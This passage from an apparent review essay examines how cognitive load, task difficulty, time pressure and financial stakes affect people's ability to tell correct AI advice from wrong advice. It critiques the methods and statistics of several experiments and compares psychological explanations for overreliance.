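Zhang and colleagues regard the mismatches in the remaining 21% as a sign that difficulty is personal, although some probably reflect noise in the recordings. But measuring difficulty person by person doesn't remove the confound, because someone who can't make out an image is likely to work hard at it and also to have no answer worth defending, while someone who recognises it at once has a low workload and a firm answer.

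After each first choice, participants rated their confidence at one of two levels, but the researchers left these ratings out of the paper. If the ratings had shown that high workload made people worse at resisting wrong advice even when they were confident in their first choice, ignorance would have been a less likely explanation.

The EEG readings come from the first choice, so they measure how demanding the image was to identify. A busy reviewer's problem comes later, when she has little attention left to weigh the AI's recommendation. The researchers also recorded workload at that stage, but used the earlier reading because they considered it a better measure of the task's own demands.

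Participants had six seconds for every choice, so the time limit alone can't explain why they did worse on high-workload images, though it may have hurt them more on those images. Pilot tests showed that six seconds was enough time to respond, but participants might have answered hard images better with a longer look. The researchers also excluded 11 of the 45 people they recruited because each had more than ten incomplete responses, and these may have been the people who struggled most with the limit. The study had no group without a time limit, so we can't tell how much the limit contributed.

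### When many people would make the same mistake

A second experiment led by Zhang, reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), used neither the EEG nor the six-second limit. Online, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They first made a set of decisions without AI, then made more with an AI's answer shown above the biography. For 97 participants, highlighting also marked the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer. The other 103 saw the answer without highlighting.

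The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI misclassified. One described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI classified her as a professor, a mistake almost anyone can spot. Another described the founder of a centre that used movement to help children overcome learning difficulties. The dataset labelled her a teacher, while the AI classified her as a psychologist. The text contained little that could settle the question, so more attention would not have helped much.

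The researchers defined difficulty as disagreement among people who had not seen the AI's answer. If a is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty score is

D = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

With five options, a can't fall below 0.2, so D runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are spread evenly. If 60% choose the most common answer, D is 0.5. The score measures how hard it is to choose, regardless of which answer is right, so a biography that misled everyone in the same way would count as easy.

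People agreed with the AI's wrong answers far more often on hard biographies, but they also gave those answers more often even without the AI. The table shows the share of people who chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Difficulty | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
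| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Without highlighting, seeing the AI's wrong answer increased the share of participants who gave that answer by 17 percentage points on easy biographies and about 22 on hard ones. Total agreement with the wrong answer differed much more, at 21% on easy biographies and 74% on hard ones, mostly because about half of the participants would have given the same wrong answer to the hard ones without the AI.

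A better comparison leaves out people who would have agreed with the AI anyway. If we assume that seeing the AI's answer never made anyone switch away from it, about 18% of the remaining people adopted its wrong answer on easy biographies, and about 46% did on hard ones. Overreliance therefore increased with difficulty, but by much less than the raw agreement rates suggest.

The highlighting appeared to help on easy biographies but not on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they have something to check it against, which they lack when they are unsure of the answer themselves. The accuracy figures fit this argument, since people working without AI classified about 93% of the easy biographies correctly but only 34% of the hard ones. Random guessing would have given 20%.

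The statistical support for this finding is weaker than the paper's unqualified subtitle implies. Across all 14 biographies, the effect of highlighting on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039). Within each difficulty level, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the AI had raised agreement, even on the easy biographies (p = 0.141). The effect of highlighting on accuracy also did not change significantly with difficulty across all 14 (p = 0.118). And with only three easy and three hard biographies, the pattern could depend on the peculiarities of one or two texts.

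The researchers analysed only the biographies on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment gives no hit rate or d′. Highlighting might have made people more sceptical of all advice on easy biographies, including correct advice. The experiment still shows that people can overrely on AI without a six-second limit or a competing task, even on decisions that nearly everyone gets right alone.

### More to read, or less to go on

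A claim can be hard to review because the file is long or because a crucial page is missing. A long file places a load on the reviewer, but she can find the answer if she keeps track of everything in it. If a crucial page is missing, no amount of effort will supply the information. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) varied something close to these two kinds of difficulty separately, which neither of Zhang's experiments did.

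Sara Salimzadeh's dissertation, *Living in the Age of AI* (2024), describes an experiment in which 258 participants planned trips with AI help. They had to find the route that took the least time and money, considering four, eight or twelve features of the trip, such as traffic and weather. Some planned trips that started immediately and saw exact values. Others planned trips for two weeks later and saw ranges, estimates or probabilities. Each person planned three trips, and the AI's advice was wrong on one of them.

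When the task was complex and uncertain, people relied on the AI more, and their reliance was less appropriate. Trust did not follow the same pattern as reliance, as in the multitasking studies, and did not change significantly with either complexity or uncertainty.

The increase in inappropriate reliance suggests that people did more than sensibly hand over harder work to the AI. But each participant received only one wrong recommendation. Participants who initially disagreed with it scored 1 for relative self-reliance if they resisted it and 0 if they gave in, while those who had already made the same mistake on their own received no score. The experiment can support conclusions about groups, but it gives a very crude measure of how well any one person tells good advice from bad.

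Complexity and uncertainty also partly overlapped. Salimzadeh gave the eight- and twelve-feature tasks more features that change over time, such as traffic, to increase uncertainty. For trips two weeks away, adding features gave people more to read and more to guess. Trips that started immediately offer a better test of load, because twelve exact values demand more attention than four but still determine the best route. Pooling both kinds of trip can't isolate the effect of load. The experiment also measured accuracy, reliance and trust but not workload, so it can't show how much load the extra features added.

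Earlier findings on complexity are mixed. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (2023), Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju reviewed 127 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers had rarely considered complexity when designing them. In one experiment they describe, people and AI together performed worse when there were more features, and in another, people struggled to detect the AI's errors when there were more features. In a third, complexity had no effect on performance, which the reviewers attribute to learning. That experiment compared house searches with three and five constraints, a much smaller difference than between four and twelve features.

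Some of the disagreement may come from researchers defining difficulty differently. Salimzadeh and colleagues define complexity by the task alone, whereas Zhang's EEG experiment measured how demanding each image was for each person. In a 2017 study, Alison Parkes found that reliance on a decision aid increased with how difficult people felt a task was, not with its objective complexity. An experienced insurance reviewer may easily get through a thick file that a new reviewer struggles to follow. Even felt difficulty doesn't always lead to acceptance, though. Shiye Cao and Chien-Ming Huang reported in 2022 that people looked at AI recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with them more often.

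### From hard cases to busy people

These experiments give good reason to think that people are worse at telling good advice from bad when they can't form a reliable answer of their own. Load could have the same effect if it stopped the insurance reviewer from working out a claim that she would have solved on a quiet day, but the difficulty studies don't show that load does this. They also can't be used to predict how much it would help to reduce her other work, because that wouldn't make the obscure clause any clearer.

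Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in 2023 because enough work always reveals the way out, which brings mazes closer to testing effort alone. A direct test of load would give the same reviewers easy and hard claims, with and without phone calls. They would judge some claims without AI and others with it, and the test would measure how well they tell good advice from bad. The easy claims would be the most informative. If reviewers get nearly all of them right on their own but can't tell good advice from bad while the phone is ringing, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. If phone calls do harm only on hard claims, the harm depends on the combination of interruption and difficulty, and relieving reviewers of other work would help most on claims they find difficult but can still solve.

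## What does time pressure change?

A deadline directly reduces the time the insurance reviewer has, rather than using it up as phone calls and obscure clauses do. Its effect is likely to depend on which parts of her work lose time. If her manager halves the time for a whole batch of claims, she can decide where to save time. She might accept the advice on routine claims without checking it and still check the unusual ones. She would then accept more advice, but her discrimination need not fall much, because the checks she skips are the ones least likely to catch an error.

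A user who gets only a brief look at each claim before the AI's recommendation appears will often have no answer of her own to compare with it. She may then be worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, even if nobody hurries her afterwards. If she instead has plenty of time to reach an answer but only a few seconds to respond to the AI's, the quickest option is to keep her own. She would then reject more advice, including correct advice.

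Higher stakes, unlike time pressure, leave a person just as much time to decide. If each mistake costs her part of a bonus, she has a reason to check more carefully, which could help her tell good advice from bad. She might also decide that following the AI is safer, which would lead her to accept more advice of both kinds.

### Less time before the advice, or less time after it

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first and then see the AI's recommendation, and tested the stages before and after the recommendation separately. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports that giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently raise reliance, while giving them less time to reconsider it usually lowered reliance. The effects also depended on the task. Lower reliance doesn't by itself show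 better judgment.

Swaroop and colleagues studied the timing of AI advice in online experiments where participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, which participants used to choose the best of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a one-line reason that was easy to verify. The screen showed everything needed to solve the puzzle, so participants who followed bad advice did not lack information.

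Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could then revise. Some got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group got no advice at all. The form of time pressure was mild. One clock counted down the whole session. Another showed a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien and turned orange and then red, but nothing happened to people who overran.

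In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant (p = 0.13). But people kept up the faster pace in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. In a second experiment, 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with the clocks or without them. Each cell in the table gives the result without the clocks, then with them.

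| When the advice appeared | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was significant (p = 0.008). The rise among people who answered first was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. In the mixed group, overreliance did not rise. Without time pressure, people in that group overrelied on advice shown with the puzzle more than people who always received it that way (p = 0.001), perhaps because advice seemed more valuable when it was scarce. That difference disappeared under time pressure. Even within this one experiment, the effect of time pressure depended on when and how often the advice appeared.

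People under time pressure may tend to keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues that fits this pattern when the AI answers first, since people given more time depended less on the AI's recommendation and more on their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues' finding about reconsideration time fits the pattern when people answer first. The rise from 36% to 44% fits neither case, but it is small, and the time limit had also rushed those people's first answers.

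### What the puzzles show about discrimination

Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the same final answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior, but did not report how often people accepted the best advice, so d′ cannot be calculated. Suppose that people shown the advice with the puzzle accepted 85% of the best recommendations when untimed. If timing them raised that to 93% while overreliance rose from 41% to 59%, d′ would have stayed at about 1.26, and they would only have become more willing to accept advice. If acceptance of the best recommendations had stayed at 85% with the same rise in overreliance, d′ would have fallen to about 0.81. The small fall in accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.74, is compatible with either case.

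The definition also counts people who would have chosen the AI's bad answer anyway. There were probably more of them under time pressure, because accuracy without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. This may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, because there were several medicines to choose from and people's own mistakes wouldn't always match the AI's.

Following the advice under time pressure was reasonable. Without the clocks, a person taking 76 seconds per puzzle would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes. With the clocks, at 41 seconds per puzzle, they would finish about 29. Multiplying by the average accuracies gives roughly 12 and 22 points, respectively. The faster worker also loses about twice as many points to mistakes. The patients were fictional, but with real ones these mistakes would matter more.

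### People who overrely and people who don't

People in these experiments differed widely, which the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who received advice into two halves by how often they followed bad recommendations. In the second experiment, the half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, both with the clocks and without them (p < 0.0001 in each case). The people who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while those who overrelied more did not reliably beat both.

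Some of that contrast comes from how the groups were formed, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations tend to score higher. The researchers partly addressed this by forming the groups using the first half of the session and comparing scores in the second half, and they found much the same pattern. This still doesn't show that there are two kinds of people, because any group can be split at the middle, and those who overrelied more may have found the puzzles harder. Questionnaires on personality and enjoyment of thinking predicted group membership only weakly, and none of the results were significant.

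Time pressure may even change which people overrely more on AI advice. In the first experiment, behaviour in an opening block with time pressure predicted overreliance in later blocks (p = 0.006), but behaviour in an opening block without it did not (p = 0.64). The second comparison included only 41 people, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. If the result holds up, though, employers couldn't identify the reviewers most likely to overrely under time pressure by watching them work without it.

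The two halves also responded differently to the timing of the advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people in the mixed group who tended to overrely scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, and were quicker when the advice came with the puzzle. These results come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups.

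### Pathologists with ten seconds

Crowdworkers treating fictional aliens have little at stake and no expertise to draw on. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology experts on a routine part of their job, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. Most had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

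The researchers used a cut-off from clinical practice to judge the estimates. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate when the AI's was also incorrect. In another 29, correct advice led an expert who had been wrong alone to a correct estimate.

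The AI overturned 19 correct judgements in the 280 assessments under the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it, a rate of 7% in each case. Time pressure therefore made no visible difference, but with counts this small, sampling error means the true rates could still differ by up to about four percentage points in either direction.

Equal counts also don't necessarily mean equal susceptibility. The experts judged each image either with the countdown in both rounds or without it in both, and their unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so they may have had fewer correct judgements for the AI to overturn. Dividing by all 280 assessments hides this and means the 7% is not a false-alarm rate. The researchers also had no group who judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 experts' reversals may have happened anyway, with a pathologist crossing the 25% line simply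 by looking again after two weeks. The main results split the overturned judgements by time pressure but not the 29 corrections, so they don't show whether pressure made the experts more willing to accept correct advice.

Experts gave more weight to the AI's predictions under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The weight on the AI's prediction was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. On a related measure, from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its prediction), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

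Estimates can move further towards the AI's prediction without more of them being overturned. Suppose an expert would put a sample at 20%, and the AI wrongly predicts 40%. If she moves 41% of the way towards the AI's prediction, she ends at about 28%. If she moves 48% of the way, she ends at nearly 30%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one overturned judgement, but the second is further from the truth.

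Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. They base this on the overturned judgements, which were on average 19 percentage points from the true value without the countdown and 28 with it. That comparison included 19 cases in each condition, with standard deviations of 17 and 21, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The shift in weight has better support because it is based on all the assessments.

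Giving the AI more weight may also have been the right response. An expert with only ten seconds makes a noisier estimate, while the AI's estimate stays just as accurate, so she should give the AI's more weight when combining the two. The countdown raised the experts' average error by 1.7 percentage points when they worked alone and by 0.5 when they had the AI, but the difference between these increases was not significant (p = 0.46). The experts also moved towards the AI's poor predictions, though less than towards its good ones.

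*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to report on the same experiment, examined cases where an expert's first estimate was wrong and the AI's prediction was close to it. Experts generally followed the AI more closely when it matched their own mistaken estimate. Under the countdown, they relied on the AI more overall, but this match made less difference. Hurried experts seem to have checked the advice less against their own opinion, which would help them when they and the AI make the same error but hurt them when only the AI is wrong.

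Rosbach and colleagues put a countdown on each image, but they acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, as it does wherever people have review quotas. A pathologist with a long queue can spend more time on a difficult slide and less on the next few, which participants in the experiment could not do.

### One hour or four

Software developers did have that choice in *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). Forty experienced freelancers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, and had either one hour or four for the whole job. The researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes, broke the work into steps, and had a language model estimate how many steps a person without AI would have needed. The offloading score is the share of steps the AI saved, (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps the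 developer took and m is the estimate for unaided work.

The average score was 0.45 for developers given one hour and 0.31 for those given four hours (p = 0.018). The one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in about 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it in 16%, compared with 23%. The two groups rated their own cognitive load almost identically (3.63 and 3.56, p = 0.881), which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires to detect load.

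Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to validate their score. They took it as established that time pressure raises reliance, and treated the higher score under the short time limit as a sign that the score works. It would therefore be circular to use the same result as proof that time pressure raises reliance. The figures on reuse and rejection have less of this problem, though they also depend on labels from a language model. None of the measures separates correct output from faulty output, so pasting in a bug counts the same as pasting in good code.

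People can offload work to AI without overrelying on it. Across the 40 developers, the offloading score had only a weak negative correlation (−0.145) with how well they could later answer questions about their own code. Eleven of them offloaded a good deal and still understood the result, including some who used the AI to learn how to build features they didn't know how to write.

Padmakumar and colleagues connect reliance to worries about longer-term effects, including loss of skill and "cognitive surrender", a term from a 2026 paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on how AI is reshaping human reasoning. A job lasting a few hours can show that people hand over more of the work when time is short, but not whether they continue to do so when they have time again. The only hint in these experiments that they might is that Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle-solvers kept up their hurried pace after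 the time pressure ended, though only within a single session.

### When mistakes cost money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, first studied performance pressure without a time limit. They used nearly the same hotel-review task as Schemmer and colleagues, and the AI was again wrong on about half of the reviews. They told 40 people that their pay was fixed and 45 that mistakes would reduce a bonus. For the second group, each error on half of the reviews took $0.80 off a possible $2, and each error on the other half took $0.10 off a possible $1.

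Unlike most experiments on time pressure, this experiment reported acceptance of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice separately. When errors were expensive, people switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.008) and resisted wrong advice about equally well (p = 0.995). When errors were cheap, they were no better than the fixed-pay group at taking correct advice (p = 0.530) and worse at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.013). Higher stakes seem to have helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, while trivial stakes seem to have made them worse at it.

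The results don't support the paper's original subtitle, "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making". Accuracy was nearly the same with fixed pay (48%) and with the bonus (49%). The effects were also tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 85 people, a difference that small could hardly be statistically significant unless the test treated each person's decisions as independent of one another. Haduong and Smith also credit pressure with reducing overreliance, but the measure they cite, relative AI reliance, concerns underreliance. When they repeated the experiment with 76 other people who also saw highlighted words, the benefit of making errors expensive was no longer significant (p = 0.553).

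An earlier version of "How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making", under a less neutral title, suggested that performance pressure might work even better when combined with time pressure. The later version reports a new experiment with 302 people that included a 30-second limit attached to the bonus. The limit made people worse at both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, most clearly when they also saw explanations. Framing the bonus as something to lose had only small and mixed effects.

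In a regression on the new data with a single variable for pressure, pressure lowered relative AI reliance by an estimated 0.022 (p = 0.078), relative self-reliance by 0.043 (p < 0.001), and overall accuracy by 0.016 (p = 0.007). Accepting less correct advice and more wrong advice always lowers d′, so this is more direct evidence of weaker discrimination than the alien puzzles or the pathologists provide, although the fall in acceptance of correct advice might be chance. The effects are small, but the task left little room for larger ones because Schemmer and colleagues' participants could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice even without a deadline.

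## Why would load raise acceptance and weaken discrimination?

When the insurance reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation between phone calls, she may have had no attention left to check it. She may instead have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or have believed the recommendation before she could doubt it. Psychologists have a theory for each possibility, and the theories suggest different remedies. A bonus for accuracy won't help much if she has no attention to spare, and taking the phone away may not help if she also skips tedious checks on quiet days.

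### No attention left to check

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Dietrich Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, explain complacency and bias mainly in terms of attention. On this capacity account, manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. She attends to the manual tasks because nobody else will do them, so she looks less often at the data behind the automation, or looks without taking them in. With only the automation's answer to go on, she follows it by default, which raises acceptance. Her discrimination falls because she lacks the evidence she would need to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

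In the 1993 experiment, people with the same three tasks caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. They evidently found some attention for the gauges, so part of the neglect came from how people divided their attention rather than how much they had. A strict version of this account, in which busy people run out of attention, therefore doesn't fit the results.

### Checking that costs more than it returns

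On the effort account, people can check the AI's answer but decide that it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, borrow this idea from behavioural economics. They argue that a person can either engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or rely on the AI. Mostly without being aware of it, people weigh the demands of each strategy, such as mental effort and time, against its benefits, such as pay or professional pride, and choose the one that seems to offer more. They overrely when engaging seems to demand too much for the benefits it offers.

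In a simplified form, a person checks when

qB > k

where q is the chance that a check will expose a mistake, B is what correcting it is worth to her, and k is what the check costs her. A ringing phone raises k, much as other tasks made each check more expensive for the invented drone operator. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to engage with explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. The clinicians wanted to replace many expensive checks with a single one.

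This account treats overreliance as a choice that depends on circumstances, whereas other theories treat it as an unavoidable bias. But it can be made to explain almost any result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because one task was too easy and the explanations for another, the law-school questions, were too complicated. That may be true, but a researcher who estimates the effort involved only after seeing the result could explain the opposite result just as well. Testing the account requires experiments that set the level of effort in advance.

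### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, and participants could solve any of them with enough effort.

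In the first study, 170 people saw only the AI's suggestion, while another 170 also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Without highlighting, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on hard mazes, but had no clear effect on easy or medium ones.

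Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when they save people a lot of work, but the evidence for a difference between easy and hard mazes is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the units of their statistical model, the estimated reduction was 0.16 on easy mazes, 0.92 on medium ones and 1.74 on hard ones. The 95% credible interval for easy mazes ran from −1.68 to 2.17, which includes the estimate for hard mazes, so highlighting may also have made a difference on easy ones.

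The second study varied the effort needed to check the explanation. For 170 new participants, the researchers described the AI's path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", beside the maze. They compared this group with the 170 people from the first study who had seen highlighting. Both explanations gave the same path, but readers of the written version had to follow it step by step to find out whether it crossed a wall.

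People who saw highlighting overrelied less than those who read directions, on both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference between written directions and no explanation. This supports the idea that an explanation has to make checking easier to help. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The result also doesn't distinguish effort from capacity, since keeping one's place in a long list of directions takes working memory as well as willingness.

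A small third study made mistakes even easier to see by turning the rest of the AI's path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People don't follow advice they know to be wrong, but a real system that could detect its own mistakes could correct them instead of marking them.

The fourth study, with 114 people and only hard mazes, varied the reward. Each person earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the study and $0.50 in the other. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so someone who always found the right exit by checking would earn an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the high bonus, and 0.25 cents more at the low one, than someone who always accepted the AI's answer. People overrelied less when the bonus was high. As in the first study, they also overrelied less when they saw highlighting.

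In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review study, by contrast, people who stood to lose more from mistakes accepted more correct advice but were no better at resisting wrong advice. The effort account can explain the difference, because a reward should increase checking only where people expect checking to work. Extra work reliably solves a maze, but it may not help people tell whether a hotel review is fake.

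In the fifth study, 76 people repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point at which people were indifferent. On average, people gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. As 100 credits were worth ten cents on a medium maze, the second difference is about two cents. The amounts people gave up measure the effort of checking separately from overreliance, which partly answers the objection that the account can explain anything.

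None of the five studies included a second task, so they show that people respond to the effort and rewards of checking, but not that busy people check less for the same reason. Their main measure was acceptance of wrong advice, which can also fall because people become more suspicious of all advice. That explanation is unlikely for the hard mazes in the first study, because highlighting also raised overall accuracy there. With 80% of the suggestions correct, general suspicion would probably have lowered accuracy.

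### Believing first and doubting later

The default-acceptance account starts from how people understand a claim. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare Spinoza's view to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new novel is taken for fact until a librarian has read it. Given enough time, people would reach the same conclusions under either view. But if Spinoza is right, interrupting the process leaves people believing false claims without weakening their belief in true ones.

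Gilbert and colleagues tested this on 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. The students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the "Hopi" word was made up. On most trials, the word "true" or "false" then appeared. On some of these trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards, they had to identify which statements had been true.

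Interrupting students with a tone cut the share of false statements they correctly identified from 55% to 35% and raised the share they called true from 21% to 33%. It did not significantly change how often they correctly identified true statements (55% without the tone, 58% with it). If we treat an answer of "true" as acceptance, d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.64, mostly because students accepted more false statements. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because interruption barely changed how often students failed to recognise a statement, and when they misidentified statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true.

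The experiment was small. Each student had only two interrupted false statements, so the 35% figure comes from at most 70 answers. The rise from 21% to 33% was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Gilbert pursued the idea in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), where participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student and then recommended a sentence or said how much they liked the student. A competing load and time pressure each made participants believe the false information.

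Later experiments have considerably narrowed Spinoza's claim. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued that the Hopi statements were unusual because learning that one is false tells you almost nothing. If a twyrin isn't a doctor, it could be anything. When they used statements that were informative when false, interruption no longer made people mistake false statements for true ones. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people with relevant background knowledge reject false statements quickly and with little effort. In 2022 Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility, and found no bias towards believing the implausible ones. People seem to accept a claim by default only when it is plausible and they know nothing that counts against it.

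In these experiments, the students saw the word "false" on the screen, so interruption kept them from retaining a correction they had already received. But the insurance reviewer has to work out from the file which of the AI's recommendations are wrong. The default-acceptance account would apply most directly to her if the system withdrew a recommendation a moment after displaying it and the phone rang just as the withdrawal appeared. The account can explain her other mistakes only in combination with one of the other two, because load must first keep her from finding the error.

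### Distraction also weakens good arguments

Older research on persuasion suggests that load could make people accept correct advice less often. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to arguments about university tuition while recording flashes on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive.

Their explanation is that persuasion depends on the thoughts people have while they listen. An attentive listener responds to a weak argument mostly with objections and to a strong one mostly with agreement. Distraction suppresses whichever kind of thought would have dominated. A distracted listener therefore notices fewer flaws in a weak argument and fewer merits in a strong one, so her reactions to the two become more alike.

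If correct AI advice comes with good reasons and wrong advice with poor ones, load should lower discrimination without raising acceptance of both. Under the capacity, effort and default-acceptance accounts, acceptance of both should rise. Suppose the invented reviewer from earlier rejects half as many recommendations of each kind under load, because she skips checks or because her doubts don't overcome her initial belief. Without load, she rejected 10% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, so those figures fall to 5% and 30%.

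| Invented reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Loses half of her rejections | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Reacts less to good and bad reasons alike | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.97 | −0.51 |

Her discrimination falls in both cases, but she accepts more correct advice in one and less in the other. How often she accepts correct advice can therefore show whether distraction is blunting her judgment, but it can't distinguish among the other three accounts.

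The few experiments that report acceptance rates for both correct and wrong advice slightly favour Petty's pattern. Under Haduong and Smith's 30-second limit, people accepted more wrong advice and, if anything, less correct advice. In Zhang and colleagues' EEG experiment, high workload made people much more likely to accept wrong advice but no more likely to accept correct advice. However, neither experiment used a second task, and hard images could have produced the result by leaving people without an answer of their own.

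The analogy with persuasion has limits too. A bare recommendation contains no argument to think about. If an AI gives convincing reasons for a wrong answer, Petty's explanation implies that a distracted reviewer should be less persuaded by them than an attentive one. Distraction also makes no difference to a reviewer who would not have read or thought about the reasons anyway.

### Telling the accounts apart

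The capacity, effort and default-acceptance accounts can be separated by changing the reviewer's circumstances and watching what she does.

| Account | Accuracy pays more | Checking gets cheaper | The second task stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She checks more only by neglecting the other task | She checks more if each check takes less attention | She checks properly again at once |
| Effort | She checks more if she expects checks to work | She checks more | She checks more only if it now seems worth the effort |
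| Default acceptance | Little changes while load blocks her doubts | She rejects more if she can finish before the interruption | She judges new advice properly but still believes what she accepted earlier |

The maze study's findings on rewards support the effort account, but its participants had attention to spare. Alami and colleagues provide better evidence about busy people. They found that higher workload raised reliance more when the AI-supported task had low priority, which suggests that the operators were partly choosing where to direct their attention. A capacity theorist could reply that priority only determines which task suffers once attention runs out. To settle this, researchers would need to pay busy people more for catching the AI's errors and also measure their performance on the other task. If they catch more errors without doing worse on the other task, they must have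 had attention to spare.

The capacity and effort accounts largely agree about cheaper checks, so the success of highlighted paths does little to separate them.

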